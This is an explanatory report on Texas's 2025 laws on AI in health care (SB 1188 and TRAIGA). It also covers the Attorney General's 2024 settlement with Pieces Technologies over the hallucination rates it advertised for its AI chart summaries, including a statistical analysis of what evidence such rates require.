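# Texas's 2025 rules on AI in medical care and the Attorney General's enforcement after the Pieces settlement

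## The Pieces settlement and the consumer law behind it

Texas regulates AI in medical care mainly through two 2025 laws. Senate Bill 1188 requires health care practitioners to review the records that AI produces and to tell patients when they use AI for diagnosis. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA) adds a second duty to tell patients about AI. The state's Attorney General (AG) can enforce both. In 2024, before either law existed, the AG settled with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose AI software summarizes hospital patients' charts, over the error rates the company advertised. The AG acted under the Texas Deceptive Trade Practices-Consumer Protection Act (DTPA), a general law against false or misleading business claims.

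The Attorney General is Texas's elected chief legal officer, whose office investigates businesses and brings civil cases for the state. It does not license doctors or approve medical software. Ken Paxton held the post during the events described here. In June 2024 he announced a "major data privacy and security initiative" aimed at technology and AI companies, among others. *Texas Attorney General Reaches Novel Generative AI Settlement* (2024), by the law firm Orrick, treated the Pieces case as another sign that he intended to pursue such companies.

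### Clinical summaries and hallucinations

An electronic health record is the digital file in which a hospital keeps a patient's history, notes, results and treatment. It grows quickly during a hospital stay, and someone has to keep summarizing it for the next shift or for the doctor who takes over after discharge. Stanford University (2026) reports that one of its hospital physicians needs 15 to 30 minutes to write a discharge summary. Generative AI can write a first draft. Stanford built its own tool to do this and tested it for ten weeks in 2025 on a 24-bed unit, where 11 physicians received drafts by secure email every morning.

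Pieces' product drafts summaries inside the patient's record. According to D Magazine, it condenses up to 6,000 pages of records into 150 words and updates the summary every two minutes.

The trouble with such drafts is hallucination, which means output that is incorrect or misleading. The researchers behind *CuraView* (2026), a system for detecting these errors, give two plain examples: "no history of diabetes" turns into "history of diabetes", and a patient acquires an appendectomy that never took place. The diabetes error is the easier one to catch, because the chart contradicts it. No line in the chart denies the appendectomy, so a checker has to look through the whole record and find nothing. (With 6,000 pages, that is a lot of looking.)

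### How the DTPA works

The DTPA forbids false, misleading or deceptive acts in trade. The AG can sue over a violation. Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024) lists penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, in addition to injunctions, which are court orders to stop.

The AG's consumer protection division can also settle with a business that has broken the Act, is breaking it or is about to, by accepting a written promise to comply. Section 17.58 of the Texas Business and Commerce Code calls this an "assurance of voluntary compliance." The parties file it with a district court, which must approve it. The AG may require the business to return customers' money as a condition.

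Signing the assurance does not admit a violation. But if the business later breaks it, the breach is prima facie evidence that the business violated the DTPA, which is enough to prove the violation unless the business rebuts it. In an ordinary suit over an advertised error rate, the state would have to prove that the rate was false or misleading, which could take a long dispute between statisticians and doctors. If the company had broken an assurance, the state could start by showing something much simpler, such as that the company had not published a definition it promised to publish.

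Despite the assurance, the state may reopen the matter at any time, and customers keep whatever right they have to sue under the Act.

None of this was new in 2024 or specific to technology. The Texas Attorney General's *Assurance of Voluntary Compliance* (2019) with Hans Texaco dealt with fuel prices during a declared disaster. It stipulated that neither the state nor the court approves of a business's practices by accepting its promise.

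### The case against Pieces

Pieces's software was already in wide use when the AG investigated. In August 2023, Pieces Technologies (2023) reported more than 1 million summaries for over 72,000 hospitalized patients within seven months of going live. By the time of the settlement, the total had passed 5.4 million, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. Doctors, nurses and case managers used the summaries to hand patients over between shifts and to plan discharges.

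The AG's announcement referred to "at least four major Texas hospitals" that were sending Pieces their patients' data in real time, but did not name them. Two Texas users were publicly known. The chief medical officer of Houston Methodist Sugar Land praised the product in the company's 2023 release, and Hospital Management reported that Children's Health, a pediatric system in North Texas, had installed it within its Epic record system.

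Pieces advertised a "critical hallucination rate" and a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%, or under 1 per 100,000, on its website, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper (2024). The AG's complaint alleged that these marketing claims may have been false, misleading or deceptive.

The claim looks odd beside the company's own earlier figure. In August 2023, Pieces Technologies put its severe hallucination rate at less than 0.1%, which is 100 times higher than the rate it later claimed. The same release also gives the rate as "<.001" with no percent sign, which as a fraction is again 0.1%. The software may have improved a hundredfold in about a year, and the chief executive, Ruben Amarasingham, did say in 2023 that the error rate was "improving rapidly". But mistakenly adding a percent sign to ".001" would produce the same change, and neither the AG's announcement nor the company's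 public reply to it explains the difference.

The AG's office filed the assurance in Dallas County on August 21, 2024 and announced it on September 18. *Litigation Roundup* (Casady, 2024) reports that the case, No. DC-24-13476, went to District Judge Gena Slaughter. Neither that report nor the AG's announcement gives a date for the judge's approval. Troutman Pepper called the settlement the first by an attorney general under a state consumer protection act to involve generative AI.

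Pieces paid no fine. What it accepted was a set of duties lasting five years:

- When it advertises a metric for its AI's output, it must define the metric and disclose how it calculated the number. Alternatively, it can have an independent auditor measure the product's performance.
- It may not make unsubstantiated claims about its products.
- It must give customers documentation covering the data behind the AI's training, the product's intended use, its limits and its possible misuses. The limits include known or reasonably knowable "risks to patients and healthcare providers", in the summary by HIPAA Journal, a publication on medical privacy.
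- It must answer the state's requests for information about its compliance.

These terms set no maximum error rate. Pieces could keep selling a product that hallucinated in one summary out of fifty, as long as it had evidence for its claims to hospitals and told them about the limits it knew of. Pieces owes these duties to its customers, the hospitals, so patients whose charts the software processes get nothing directly.

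### What it takes to show a rate below 1 in 100,000

Suppose that the true rate of severe errors is *p* and that errors strike summaries independently of one another. The chance that *n* checked summaries contain no severe error at all is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, a company needs a clean run so long that a product with exactly that rate would manage it only 5% of the time:

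(1 − 0.00001)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99999 ≈ 299,600.

Statisticians call the shortcut the "rule of three". Because ln 0.05 is about −3, if *n* outputs contain no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3/*n*. Getting that limit down to 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 checked summaries with no errors.

That figure assumes the sample contains no severe errors. One severe error would raise the required sample size to roughly 474,000 summaries, and two would raise it to about 630,000. The calculation also assumes that errors in different summaries are independent, which is generous because Pieces' 2023 figures work out to about 14 summaries per patient, and a mistake in one summary may well recur in the patient's next one.

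In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a study of AI advice in African primary care, reviewers judged only one of 1,469 responses to be irrelevant to the patient's problem. Even so, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval was 0.4%, which is 400 times the rate that Pieces advertised.

Pieces had generated enough summaries to measure the rate, but checking them is slow. If a clinician took five minutes to compare each summary with the chart, 300,000 summaries would take 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of full-time work for one person. A team could do it, and software could do some of the sifting. But neither the AG's announcement nor the company's reply gives the number of summaries that anyone checked, so a reader cannot tell whether the rate was actually measured.

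Even a well-measured error rate means little unless readers know what unit the 100,000 refers to. In 2023 Amarasingham set a target of less than one error per million "summaries generated", so the unit was probably the summary. At 14 summaries per patient, a rate of 1 in 100,000 summaries would mean a severe error for about one patient in 7,000. If the unit were the word, a product with 150-word summaries could meet the advertised rate and still make a severe error in about one summary in 670. The rate also depends on when errors are counted, because Pieces credited "human-in-the-loop supervision" for part of its low rate. If errors are counted after people have corrected the drafts, the rate describes the software and the human checking together, and a hospital that cut back on the checking could not rely on it.

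A reported rate of "severe" hallucinations also depends on which errors count as severe. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) proposes grading errors in medical summaries as "major" if they affect diagnosis or management and "minor" otherwise. In *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, a 290-bed Japanese hospital applied these grades to AI-drafted discharge summaries and found 19 hallucinations, 10 of them major. By counting only the major ones, the hospital could have reported a rate about half as high for the same summaries.

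Abridge, another company that sells AI for clinical notes, uses a different threshold. It calls an unsupported claim "major" if most clinicians would agree that, left uncorrected, it would most likely harm care or would carry a non-trivial chance of substantial harm. The invented appendectomy would be very serious in the chart of a patient with abdominal pain, because a doctor might rule out appendicitis, but it might never matter in the chart of a patient recovering from a knee operation. Two honest companies could grade the same error differently and advertise quite different rates for equally good software.

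### Two accounts of one document

The Attorney General and Pieces publicly disagreed about the settlement they had just signed. The Texas Attorney General's office announced in its September 18 press release (2024) that its investigation had found "deceptive claims" that put the public interest at risk. It described the case as being about the accuracy and safety of the company's products.

Pieces objected within a day. In a statement carried by Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024), the company denied wrongdoing and said its hallucination rate was accurate. It argued that the assurance never mentions product safety and deals only with how the company reported hallucination rates under its own severity scale. It added that no industry-wide scale exists for hallucinations in hospital summaries and that the matter involved no financial penalty.

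Pieces was right about the money, but its reply goes too far on safety. The dispute did start with advertised error rates, and the AG published no evidence that an error in a summary had hurt anyone. But the settlement requires Pieces to document the risks its product poses to patients, so it is about safety whether or not it uses the word.

The lack of an industry standard is a fair point, and it supports the AG's case at least as much as it supports Pieces'. If everyone in the trade meant the same thing by "severe", a percentage alone might be enough. But nobody else used Pieces' scale, so a hospital could not interpret the percentage without a definition, which the assurance now requires.

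The AG's office overstated things too. It led its announcement with a finding of deception, but further down it said only that the metrics were "likely inaccurate" and "may have deceived hospitals". It gave no error rate of its own to compare with the company's. It also announced that Pieces would ensure that hospital staff understand how far to rely on the software, but the assurance requires Pieces to give customers documentation, which staff may not read.

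No court decided whether the advertised rate was true, whether it misled a hospital, or whether an undefined metric is deceptive under the DTPA when the buyer is a large hospital with its own doctors and lawyers. The assurance therefore sets no precedent on those questions. Another company with a similar number on its website can learn from the assurance what worries the AG and what the AG was willing to accept in 2024, but not what the law requires.

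### After the settlement

After the first year, Pieces may ask the AG to rescind the assurance, and the document lists new laws among the factors in that decision. By the end of that year, Texas had passed both SB 1188 and TRAIGA, so the company could at least argue that the legislature had now dealt with medical AI directly. Neither side appears to have announced a request, a rescission or any other change to the terms. Unless the assurance is rescinded or changed, its five-year term ends in 2029.

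On September 30, 2025, Smarter Technologies, which sells software for hospital billing and administration, announced that it had bought Pieces and was launching SmarterNotes, a product built on Pieces' technology. The private equity firm New Mountain Capital backs Smarter Technologies, according to Dallas Innovates' *Dallas’ Smarter Technologies Acquires Irving-Based Pieces, Launches ‘SmarterNotes’ Clinical AI Solution*. Pieces' software had by then produced more than 10 million documents.

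The assurance binds successors, so the promises should have survived the sale, although how far they extend to the rest of the buyer's business may depend on how the two companies structured the deal. That could matter because the new owner, Smarter Technologies, launched SmarterNotes with the claim that it ensures "every note is accurate", which is bolder in one respect than the earlier Pieces marketing. The claim contains no metric, so the duty to define metrics does not apply to it, but the ban on unsubstantiated claims might.

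## The practitioner's duty to review AI records and tell patients under SB 1188

SB 1188 is a law about electronic health records, and only one of its twelve sections deals with AI. Other sections require health care businesses to store records in the United States, give parents immediate access to their children's records, and include a separate space in each record for the patient's sex at birth. The Act also bars credit scores and voter registration from the records.

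Most of the House debate on May 22, 2025, was about recording patients' sex, according to The Texas Tribune's *Texas may require medical records list patients’ sex assigned at birth* (2025). Anyone interpreting what legislators meant by the AI rule therefore has to rely mostly on its wording and earlier drafts.

### What section 183.005 requires

Under the final text, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188*, a health care practitioner may use AI "for diagnostic purposes" if:

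- the practitioner is acting within the scope of their license, "regardless of the use of artificial intelligence";
- no other state or federal law restricts or prohibits that particular use; and
- the practitioner reviews "all records created with artificial intelligence" in a manner consistent with the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records.

A practitioner who uses AI in this way must also disclose it to their patients.

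"Diagnostic purposes" includes recommendations on a course of treatment based on the patient's record, so software that suggests a drug for a disease the doctor has already identified would count.

These duties fall on individual practitioners, meaning anyone licensed, certified or otherwise authorized to provide health care services in Texas, including nurses and pharmacists. The hospital that buys the software and the company that sells it have no duties under this section. Nursing homes fall outside the Act's definition of "covered entity", but a doctor who treats patients in one is still a practitioner and must follow the AI rule.

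Under the license condition, using software does not expand a practitioner's scope of practice. Someone whose license does not cover diagnosing a disease may not diagnose it, even if a program supplies the answer.

Under the condition about other laws, a diagnostic use of AI that breaks another law also violates SB 1188 and may bring its penalties, but the condition creates no new prohibition. SB 815, from the same session, is one example of a Texas restriction on AI. According to *Legislative Report* (Benton, Holter and Williamson, 2025), written for the Texas Board of Nursing, SB 815 stops the agents who review care for health plans from using an AI algorithm as the sole basis for denying, delaying or changing that care.

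The review condition is harder to interpret because of the words "all records". Suppose two doctors in the same clinic use an AI scribe to write their notes, but only one also uses AI to help with diagnoses. Read literally, section 183.005 requires that doctor to review every AI-created record, including the scribe's notes, while the other may have no review duty under the section. A court could avoid this odd result by limiting "all records" to those connected with the diagnostic use, but the legislature did not write that limit into the Act.

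### How the rule changed on its way through the legislature

Senator Lois Kolkhorst filed the bill on February 7, 2025. The AI rule went through three main versions:

| Version | Uses of AI covered | Review | Telling patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filed, February 7 | "Diagnostic or other purposes" | Ensure that information from AI is accurate before entering it in the record | No duty |
| Senate committee, March 31 | Diagnostic purposes | Review all AI-created records to ensure that the data is "accurate and properly managed" | Required |
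| House floor, May 22 | Diagnostic purposes | Review all AI-created records consistently with Medical Board standards, as a condition of using AI | Required |

The filed version, the Texas Legislature's *Texas Senate Bill SB1188* (2025), would have settled several questions that the final law leaves open. Its phrase "other purposes" would have covered scribes and summary tools, whether or not they helped with a diagnosis. It would also have required the review to happen before the information went into the chart, where the next doctor might rely on it.

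The Senate's health committee dropped both features in its substitute, *S.B. No. 1188* (2025), and added the duty to tell patients. The committee passed the substitute by 8 votes to 1, and the full Senate passed the bill on April 7 by 23 votes to 7. The House State Affairs Committee did not amend it, and the Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis* for that committee still describes a duty to ensure that the data is "accurate and properly managed".

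A floor amendment by Representative Greg Bonnen, the bill's House sponsor, replaced "who uses" with "may use", which turned a duty on practitioners who use AI into a permission with conditions. It also replaced the accuracy language with the Medical Board standard. According to the Texas Tribune, the amendment makes explicit that the bill does not ban medical professionals from using AI.

The House passed the amended bill on May 23 by 86 votes to 49, with three members present and not voting. On May 28, the Senate agreed to the House's changes by 23 votes to 8. The bill became law on June 20, according to BillTrack50's *TX SB1188*, and took effect on September 1. Its AI rule applies to electronic health records prepared on or after that date.

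Bonnen's amendment made the review duty easier to satisfy. The Senate's wording required a doctor to review records "to ensure" that the data was accurate, so an error that survived the review would have been some evidence that the doctor had failed. The final law requires the doctor to follow the Medical Board's standards when reviewing records. A doctor who does so and still misses an appendectomy that the AI made up can argue that she complied.

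The change also gave practitioners a technical defense. The Senate's version said that they "shall review" AI records. The final law lets them use AI "if" they review the records, which implies but does not state that they may not use it otherwise. Elsewhere in the same Act, a covered entity may amend a patient's recorded sex "only if" certain facts are true, so a lawyer defending a doctor could argue that the drafters left out "only" here on purpose.

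The argument is probably weak, because the three conditions would have no effect if a practitioner could ignore them. TMLT's *Texas physicians must disclose use of AI under new state rules*, a guide from a physician liability insurer, treats diagnostic AI as allowed only when the practitioner meets the conditions. The duty to tell patients does not raise this problem, because the legislature used the word "must" for it.

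The Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025), dated June 10, could mislead readers about the rule's scope. It describes the final bill as covering AI for "diagnostic or other purposes", although the Senate committee had removed "or other" in March. The enacted text controls. The analysis also gives the bill author's broader aim, that AI "should not replace the role of the physician with regard to medical records". That sounds like a concern with records in general, so someone arguing for a wide reading of "diagnostic purposes" could cite it.

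### What the Medical Board's standard demands

The Texas Medical Board, which licenses and disciplines the state's physicians, sets its records standard in section 163.1 of its part of the *Texas Administrative Code*. A record must be a "complete, contemporaneous, and legible" account of each patient encounter. Where they apply, it must include the reason for the visit, relevant history, examination findings, test results, diagnosis, care plan, medications, and other items such as communications with the patient. The rule does not mention AI or give a method for reviewing a record.

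The closest the Board's rule comes is a parenthetical after "physical examination findings", requiring physicians to ensure that "any pre-populated fields contain current and accurate patient information". The Board may well have been thinking of templates and text carried over from the last visit. But a field that AI fills in before the doctor sees it is also pre-populated in the ordinary sense, so the rule may have restored part of the accuracy duty that the House removed. Because of its placement, the parenthetical may not cover the diagnosis or the plan.

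The rule also requires any amendment to a record to show its date and author and leave the original text legible. So a doctor who finds an AI error after the note has entered the record must leave the error visible beside the correction. Fixing a draft before it becomes part of the record probably does not count as an amendment.

A doctor reviewing a note to this standard would check that it contains every required element that applies, that any pre-filled findings are current and belong to the patient, and that later corrections are marked as such. The rule does not require the doctor to compare the note with the recording, the scan or the older chart, to spend a minimum time on the review, or to record that it happened. A doctor who reads the draft through and signs it can fairly argue that this was enough.

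A practitioner probably has to read the AI records herself. The Board's rule allows a physician's delegate to document a visit, but section 183.005 requires that "the practitioner reviews" what AI has created.

The Board's rule suits other professions less well because it was written for encounters "by a physician or delegate", while SB 1188 applies to everyone licensed to provide health care. A pharmacist who uses AI to recommend a treatment has to review the resulting records by a standard written for doctors' visits.

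The House tied the review of AI records to a Board rule that predated the bill, which helps to explain the gaps. The Board published its current rules on January 9, 2025, about a month before Kolkhorst filed her bill, according to TMLT's *Revised TMB rules now in effect*. The new records chapter was shorter than the one it replaced and less detailed about what a record must contain.

An advantage of this arrangement is that the Board can amend its own rule without waiting for the legislature to meet again. It could, for instance, require doctors to check AI summaries against the chart.

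### Whether the agencies have filled the gaps

Section 183.012 requires the head of the state's Health and Human Services Commission, the Medical Board, the Department of Licensing and Regulation, the Department of Insurance and the other relevant regulators to sign a memorandum of understanding. They must also adopt rules "as necessary" to carry out the Act, which leaves them to decide whether any are needed. The section sets no deadline for the memorandum or the rules.

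No signed memorandum appears to be public, and there is little sign of rules. In spring 2026, the only proposal on the Texas Medical Board's *Rule Changes* page concerned radiologic technicians. That page lists pending proposals, so it would not show a rule the Board had already adopted. But the Board's *TMB Bulletin* (2026), sent to physicians in March, covered four other 2025 laws in its section on important legislative changes and left out SB 1188.

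Other boards seem to have paid the Act little attention at first. The nursing board's July 2025 staff report included SB 815, the law on AI in health plan reviews, but not SB 1188, even though nurses are practitioners under it. The Texas State Board of Pharmacy's *89th Texas Legislative Session Pharmacy Bill Update*, which marked the new laws that would need rules, also omitted the Act. Both lists date from before the Act took effect, so they are weak evidence about what the boards did later.

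In October 2025, a month after the duties began, a Texas Medical Association official advised doctors to watch for future guidance and to ask the vendors of their record systems about compliance, according to Pierce's *New Law Requires Texas Physicians to Disclose AI, Provide Guardians EHR Access*.

### What counts as AI, and what patients must hear

SB 1188 does not define "artificial intelligence", so it is unclear which older automated tools it covers. Heart monitors, for example, have printed automatic readings of the heart's rhythm for decades. If those readings count as AI, many Texas doctors must tell their patients about the use of a tool they have never thought of as AI.

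The Act's text arguably supports a narrower meaning of AI. Its provision on recorded sex refers to "any algorithm or decision assistance tool" that helps a practitioner make treatment decisions. The legislature chose a different term for section 183.005, which suggests that AI covers less than every algorithm. That may leave out a simple calculator for drug doses. The difference in wording does not help much in classifying a risk score that a hospital built by machine learning and then froze into a fixed formula.

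The Act also sets no form, wording or time for telling patients about the AI. A practitioner might do it in a conversation before the examination, on an intake form, on a sign in the waiting room, or at the bottom of a report that the patient reads a week later. TRAIGA, which took effect four months after SB 1188, does set a deadline for its own disclosure. SB 1188 gives patients no right to refuse the AI and does not require practitioners to explain what the AI contributed to the diagnosis.

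The sample notices in TMLT's guide show how differently practices could read the duty. Under the sample for scribes, patients opt in and renew their consent every year, which is far more than SB 1188 requires. The sample for imaging says that the radiologist "may use" AI as a supportive tool, so a patient who reads it still does not know whether AI had any part in reading their scan. The Act requires disclosure of "the practitioner's use of that technology", and it is unclear whether a notice of possible use is enough. It might be, since the practitioner owes the disclosure to "the practitioner's patients" as a group, which fits a general notice at least as well as an individual one.

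### Three tools

The duties clearly apply to a radiologist who uses AI to read scans. If software marks a spot on a chest scan and suggests lung cancer, the radiologist who considers the suggestion is using AI for diagnostic purposes. She must review the records it helped to create and tell the patient that she used it. Radiologists often never meet their patients, so she could put the notice in her report, or the clinic that takes the scan could hand it out beforehand. The doctor who ordered the scan and acts on her report may also be "using" the AI indirectly, and the Act does not settle whether he must tell the patient too.

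An AI scribe listens to the visit and drafts the note. If it only writes down what the doctor and patient said, including a diagnosis the doctor reached alone, it probably falls outside section 183.005. The section applies once the scribe proposes a diagnosis the doctor had not mentioned or adds a treatment to the plan. Some scribes are harder to classify. The product in TMLT's sample notice, for example, helps staff recommend ICD-10 codes, the standard diagnosis codes on medical bills. Choosing a code that matches the doctor's stated diagnosis is clerical work, but choosing one for a more specific disease than the doctor named starts to look like a recommendation on a diagnosis.

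Hospital summary tools like the one Pieces sells are the hardest to classify. A chart summary need not recommend anything, but section 183.005 depends on the practitioner's purpose, and people use the same summary for different purposes. A case manager who reads it to arrange a patient's ride home is not diagnosing anyone, but a night doctor is arguably doing so when reading it to work out why the patient has a fever.

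One could reasonably reply that the night doctor is making the diagnosis herself and using the software only to find information, as she would use a search box. The Act's own example of a diagnostic use is AI that makes recommendations, and a plain summary makes none. On that view, the duty would begin only when the tool suggested a likely cause or a next step. The drafting history supports this narrower reading, because the Senate removed words that would have covered summaries regardless of their purpose. A cautious hospital would still have its doctors review the summaries and tell patients about them, since notice is easy to give and no court or agency appears to have settled the point.

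### How much a review can catch

How well section 183.005 protects patients depends heavily on whether practitioners notice the AI's mistakes, which is much easier with some tools than others. A doctor checking an AI scribe's note recently saw the patient and remembers much of what the patient said. A radiologist checking an AI's reading of a scan can look at the scan herself. But a doctor who receives an AI summary of a long hospital stay may never have read the chart, and often wants the summary for that reason.

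A practitioner who checks an AI summary against the chart loses much of the time that the tool saved. If she reads only the summary, she can catch contradictions and statements that make no medical sense, but she will miss false statements that are plausible. The Medical Board's rule does not clearly require her to do more than read the summary.

The Japanese hospital that graded its AI-drafted discharge summaries found hallucinations, so people can catch such errors when they look for them. This is much weaker evidence that a doctor with a full ward would catch one after seeing two hundred good drafts in a row.

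Better software does not necessarily make signed records more accurate, because doctors may catch fewer errors as they come to trust it. Suppose that one draft in 50 contains a serious error and that doctors catch 80% of those errors. One signed record in 250 is then seriously wrong. If the software improves until only one draft in 200 has a serious error, but doctors catch only 20% of them, the result is still one signed record in 250. These numbers are invented. A hospital could measure its own by planting known errors in test drafts and counting how many its doctors find, but SB 1188 does not require anyone to do so.

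## The second duty to tell patients under TRAIGA

SB 1188 requires practitioners to tell patients about AI only when they use it for diagnosis. TRAIGA, in force since January 1, 2026, adds a duty that may cover all uses of AI in care, depending on the meaning of one badly drafted subsection.

Representative Giovanni Capriglione wrote the bill. Most of it has little to do with medicine. It forbids anyone to deploy AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to push people toward self-harm or crime, and it bars government bodies from giving people social scores. The health care duty is a single sentence in a section that otherwise deals with government agencies.

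Unlike SB 1188, TRAIGA defines AI. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* defines an AI system as any machine-based system that "infers from the inputs the system receives" how to produce its outputs, such as a recommendation, a prediction or a piece of text, if those outputs can affect the physical world or a virtual one. Scribes, chart summarizers and scan readers built on machine learning clearly qualify. It is less clear whether an old heart monitor does, because if programmers wrote all its rules by hand, it arguably doesn't infer how to generate its outputs.

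### What section 552.051(f) requires

The duty is in chapter 552 of the Business and Commerce Code, the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025). When AI is "used in relation to health care service or treatment", the provider must give a disclosure to the patient or the patient's personal representative no later than the date the provider first provides the service or treatment, or, in an emergency, as soon as reasonably possible.

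The notice must be clear, conspicuous and "written in plain language". It may not use a dark pattern, which is an interface designed to undermine the user's choice, such as a screen that hides the notice behind a large "continue" button. The provider may use a hyperlink to a separate web page, and must give the notice even if the use of AI would be obvious to any reasonable person.

Several of these words are imprecise. The chapter does not define "provider", for example. It defines health care services in terms of services from a licensed individual, which suggests that the provider is the doctor or nurse. But a hospital also provides treatment in the ordinary sense, and it prints the forms.

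Because the deadline is a date rather than a time, a patient could apparently have a scan in the morning and get the notice at checkout. "First provided" is hard to apply to patients already in treatment, such as someone who has been coming since 2019 to a clinic that buys an AI scribe in 2026. A court would probably treat that patient's next visit as a new service, since otherwise the deadline would have passed years before the clinic had the software.

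It is also unclear whether the notice must be in writing. "Written in plain language" could just mean "plainly worded". But *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws* (Pierce, 2025), a Texas Medical Association article, describes the TRAIGA notices as written ones, so a clinic that relies on a spoken notice is taking a risk.

### "Used" or "interacting"

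Subsection (f) defines the notice only by reference to "the disclosure under Subsection (b)". Under Subsection (b), government agencies that offer an AI system for the public to interact with must tell each consumer that "the consumer is interacting with an artificial intelligence system". That statement works for a chatbot on a state website, but it would be false for software that reads an X-ray while the patient sits in the waiting room, because the patient is not interacting with the software.

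The duty can be read to cover any AI used in care, or only AI that the patient deals with. *Texas Requires Providers to Make Disclosures to Patients*, a client alert from the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory, takes the broad reading and applies the duty to "virtually any AI system" used in connection with health care. *New Texas Laws Require AI Disclosure in Healthcare*, from the Texas firm Hendershot Cowart, also reads it broadly, listing imaging analysis and wearable sensors alongside chatbots. Pierce takes the narrow reading, describing a duty on providers of care in which the patient "interacts with" an AI system.

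Reed Smith, another law firm, calls the language "clunky". It predicts that the authorities will require notice from organizations that use AI in relation to care, but it describes the notice as telling consumers that they are interacting with AI, which does not resolve the problem. None of these publications supports its reading with the statute's text, so they are better evidence of what clinics are being told than of what the law means.

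The text gives the broad reading a good deal of support:

- The legislature wrote "intended to interact with consumers" in subsection (b) and chose different words, "used in relation to", for subsection (f).
- Subsection (f) ties the deadline to the date of care and not to any interaction.
- It provides for emergencies and personal representatives. An unconscious patient can't interact with anything, yet someone has to receive the notice for them.
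- TRAIGA tells courts to construe it broadly, and one of its stated purposes is transparency about the risks of AI in use.

The narrow reading rests mainly on the borrowed notice. If a provider must say only that the patient is interacting with AI, the duty makes sense only where that is true. The chapter also forbids any reading that imposes a requirement adversely affecting a person's rights, including free speech, and a doctor forced to tell patients something false could fairly object. Finally, "in relation to" has no obvious limit and could cover even the software that schedules the appointment.

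The broad reading is probably better, because it requires a court to adjust the wording of the notice to fit the facts ("we use AI in your care"), whereas the narrow reading requires it to ignore the legislature's wording on when the duty applies. No court appears to have decided the question, and the Texas Legislature's bill analysis from May 2025 only restates both subsections.

### What the earlier bill and a sister law add

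Capriglione's *H.B. No. 149*, as introduced, required only government agencies to disclose. Under its one sentence about medicine, any disclosure in a health care service "may be prescribed to a consumer through entry waiver forms", meaning the paperwork a patient signs on arrival. The final law turned that option into a duty on providers and dropped the reference to waiver forms.

The final law does not prohibit giving the notice on an intake form. A prominent notice on the first page could be clear and conspicuous, but a sentence in the middle of page six probably would not be.

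The introduced bill would also have let consumers appeal an AI system's decision that harmed their health, welfare, safety or fundamental rights, and obtain an explanation of the AI's role in the decision. The final law contains neither right.

In the same session, Texas lawmakers approved a much vaguer notice for public hospitals. *S.B. No. 1964*, a law on government use of AI, lets them meet its notice requirement with a "generalized statement" in consent forms that AI may be used in treatment. An earlier amendment would have required a standardized statement in every patient consent form, but a later one, on third reading, softened the wording to "may satisfy".

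Private clinics can't rely on that provision. It also applies only "for the purposes of" its own section, so a public hospital still has to meet TRAIGA separately. A clinic could still cite the provision as a sign that legislators found "may be used" acceptable. The state could answer that legislators expressly allowed such a statement there but not in TRAIGA.

### The two duties compared

| | SB 1188 | TRAIGA |
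|---|---|---|
| Trigger | AI used for diagnostic purposes, including treatment recommendations | AI "used in relation to" care, or only AI the patient interacts with |
| Person bound | The individual practitioner | The "provider" of the service or treatment |
| Timing | No deadline | By the date the service or treatment is first provided |
| Form | None specified | Clear, conspicuous, in plain language, without dark patterns; hyperlink allowed |
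| Emergency exception | None | As soon as reasonably possible |

Suppose a man comes to a clinic with a sore wrist. AI software marks a possible hairline fracture on his scan, and the doctor agrees. An AI scribe drafts the visit note. Two days later, the man asks through the patient portal whether he can take ibuprofen with his blood pressure tablets, and AI answers.

SB 1188 applies to the scan because the doctor used AI to reach a diagnosis, but TRAIGA covers it only on the broad reading, since the patient never interacted with the software.

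If the scribe only wrote down what the doctor and patient said, the note probably falls outside SB 1188's duty to tell patients. On the broad reading of TRAIGA, the patient must be told about the scribe. On the narrow reading, the clinic could argue that he was talking to his doctor, not to the software. He could reply that the software recorded his words and turned them into his medical record, which is a kind of interaction, though most people wouldn't call it that.

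If the AI sends the portal answer by itself, TRAIGA applies on either reading. If the AI only drafts the answer and the doctor checks and sends it, it is again doubtful whether TRAIGA applies on the narrow reading. *Disclosure Without Control* (Ashoo, 2026) points out that California's law expressly exempts AI-generated messages that a licensed provider has read and reviewed. Texas has no such exemption. SB 1188 probably applies too if the doctor relies on the draft, because advice about ibuprofen based on the man's records is a treatment recommendation. A message confirming the time of his next appointment would not be a treatment recommendation.

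One notice could cover all of this. It would have to be in writing, reach the patient before care begins, be separate from the other paperwork, and list diagnosis as one of the uses of AI. Wording like this would probably be enough: "We use AI software to help read scans, suggest diagnoses and treatments, and write visit notes. AI also writes some of the replies you get through the patient portal." The clinic could give the notice on the doctor's behalf.

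A vaguer notice is riskier. TMLT's sample for practices with several tools opens with a statement that "certain artificial intelligence (AI) tools" help the practice run efficiently and enhance its services, but the opening doesn't mention diagnosis, so a practice would need to add it further down. The law firm Phelps Dunbar's August guide, *AI in Health Care* (2026), warns that a single consent form may not be enough when a clinic uses different tools for transcription, diagnosis and treatment. That is a good reason to list the uses, but not necessarily to give patients three forms.

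### Whether patients know

*Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reports a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 U.S. adults. Sixteen percent said that, to the best of their knowledge, a health care provider had ever used AI in their care, 37% said no provider had, and 46% were not sure.

Doctors' answers look very different. The American Medical Association's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026) says that 81% of physicians use AI in their practices. The two figures alone don't show that most patients are unaware their doctors use AI.

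The full report, the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), labels the 81% "any awareness or use". That figure combines the 72% of physicians who had at least one of 17 listed uses in their practice with the 9% who were unsure which uses their practice offered, so it is not quite the share who use AI.

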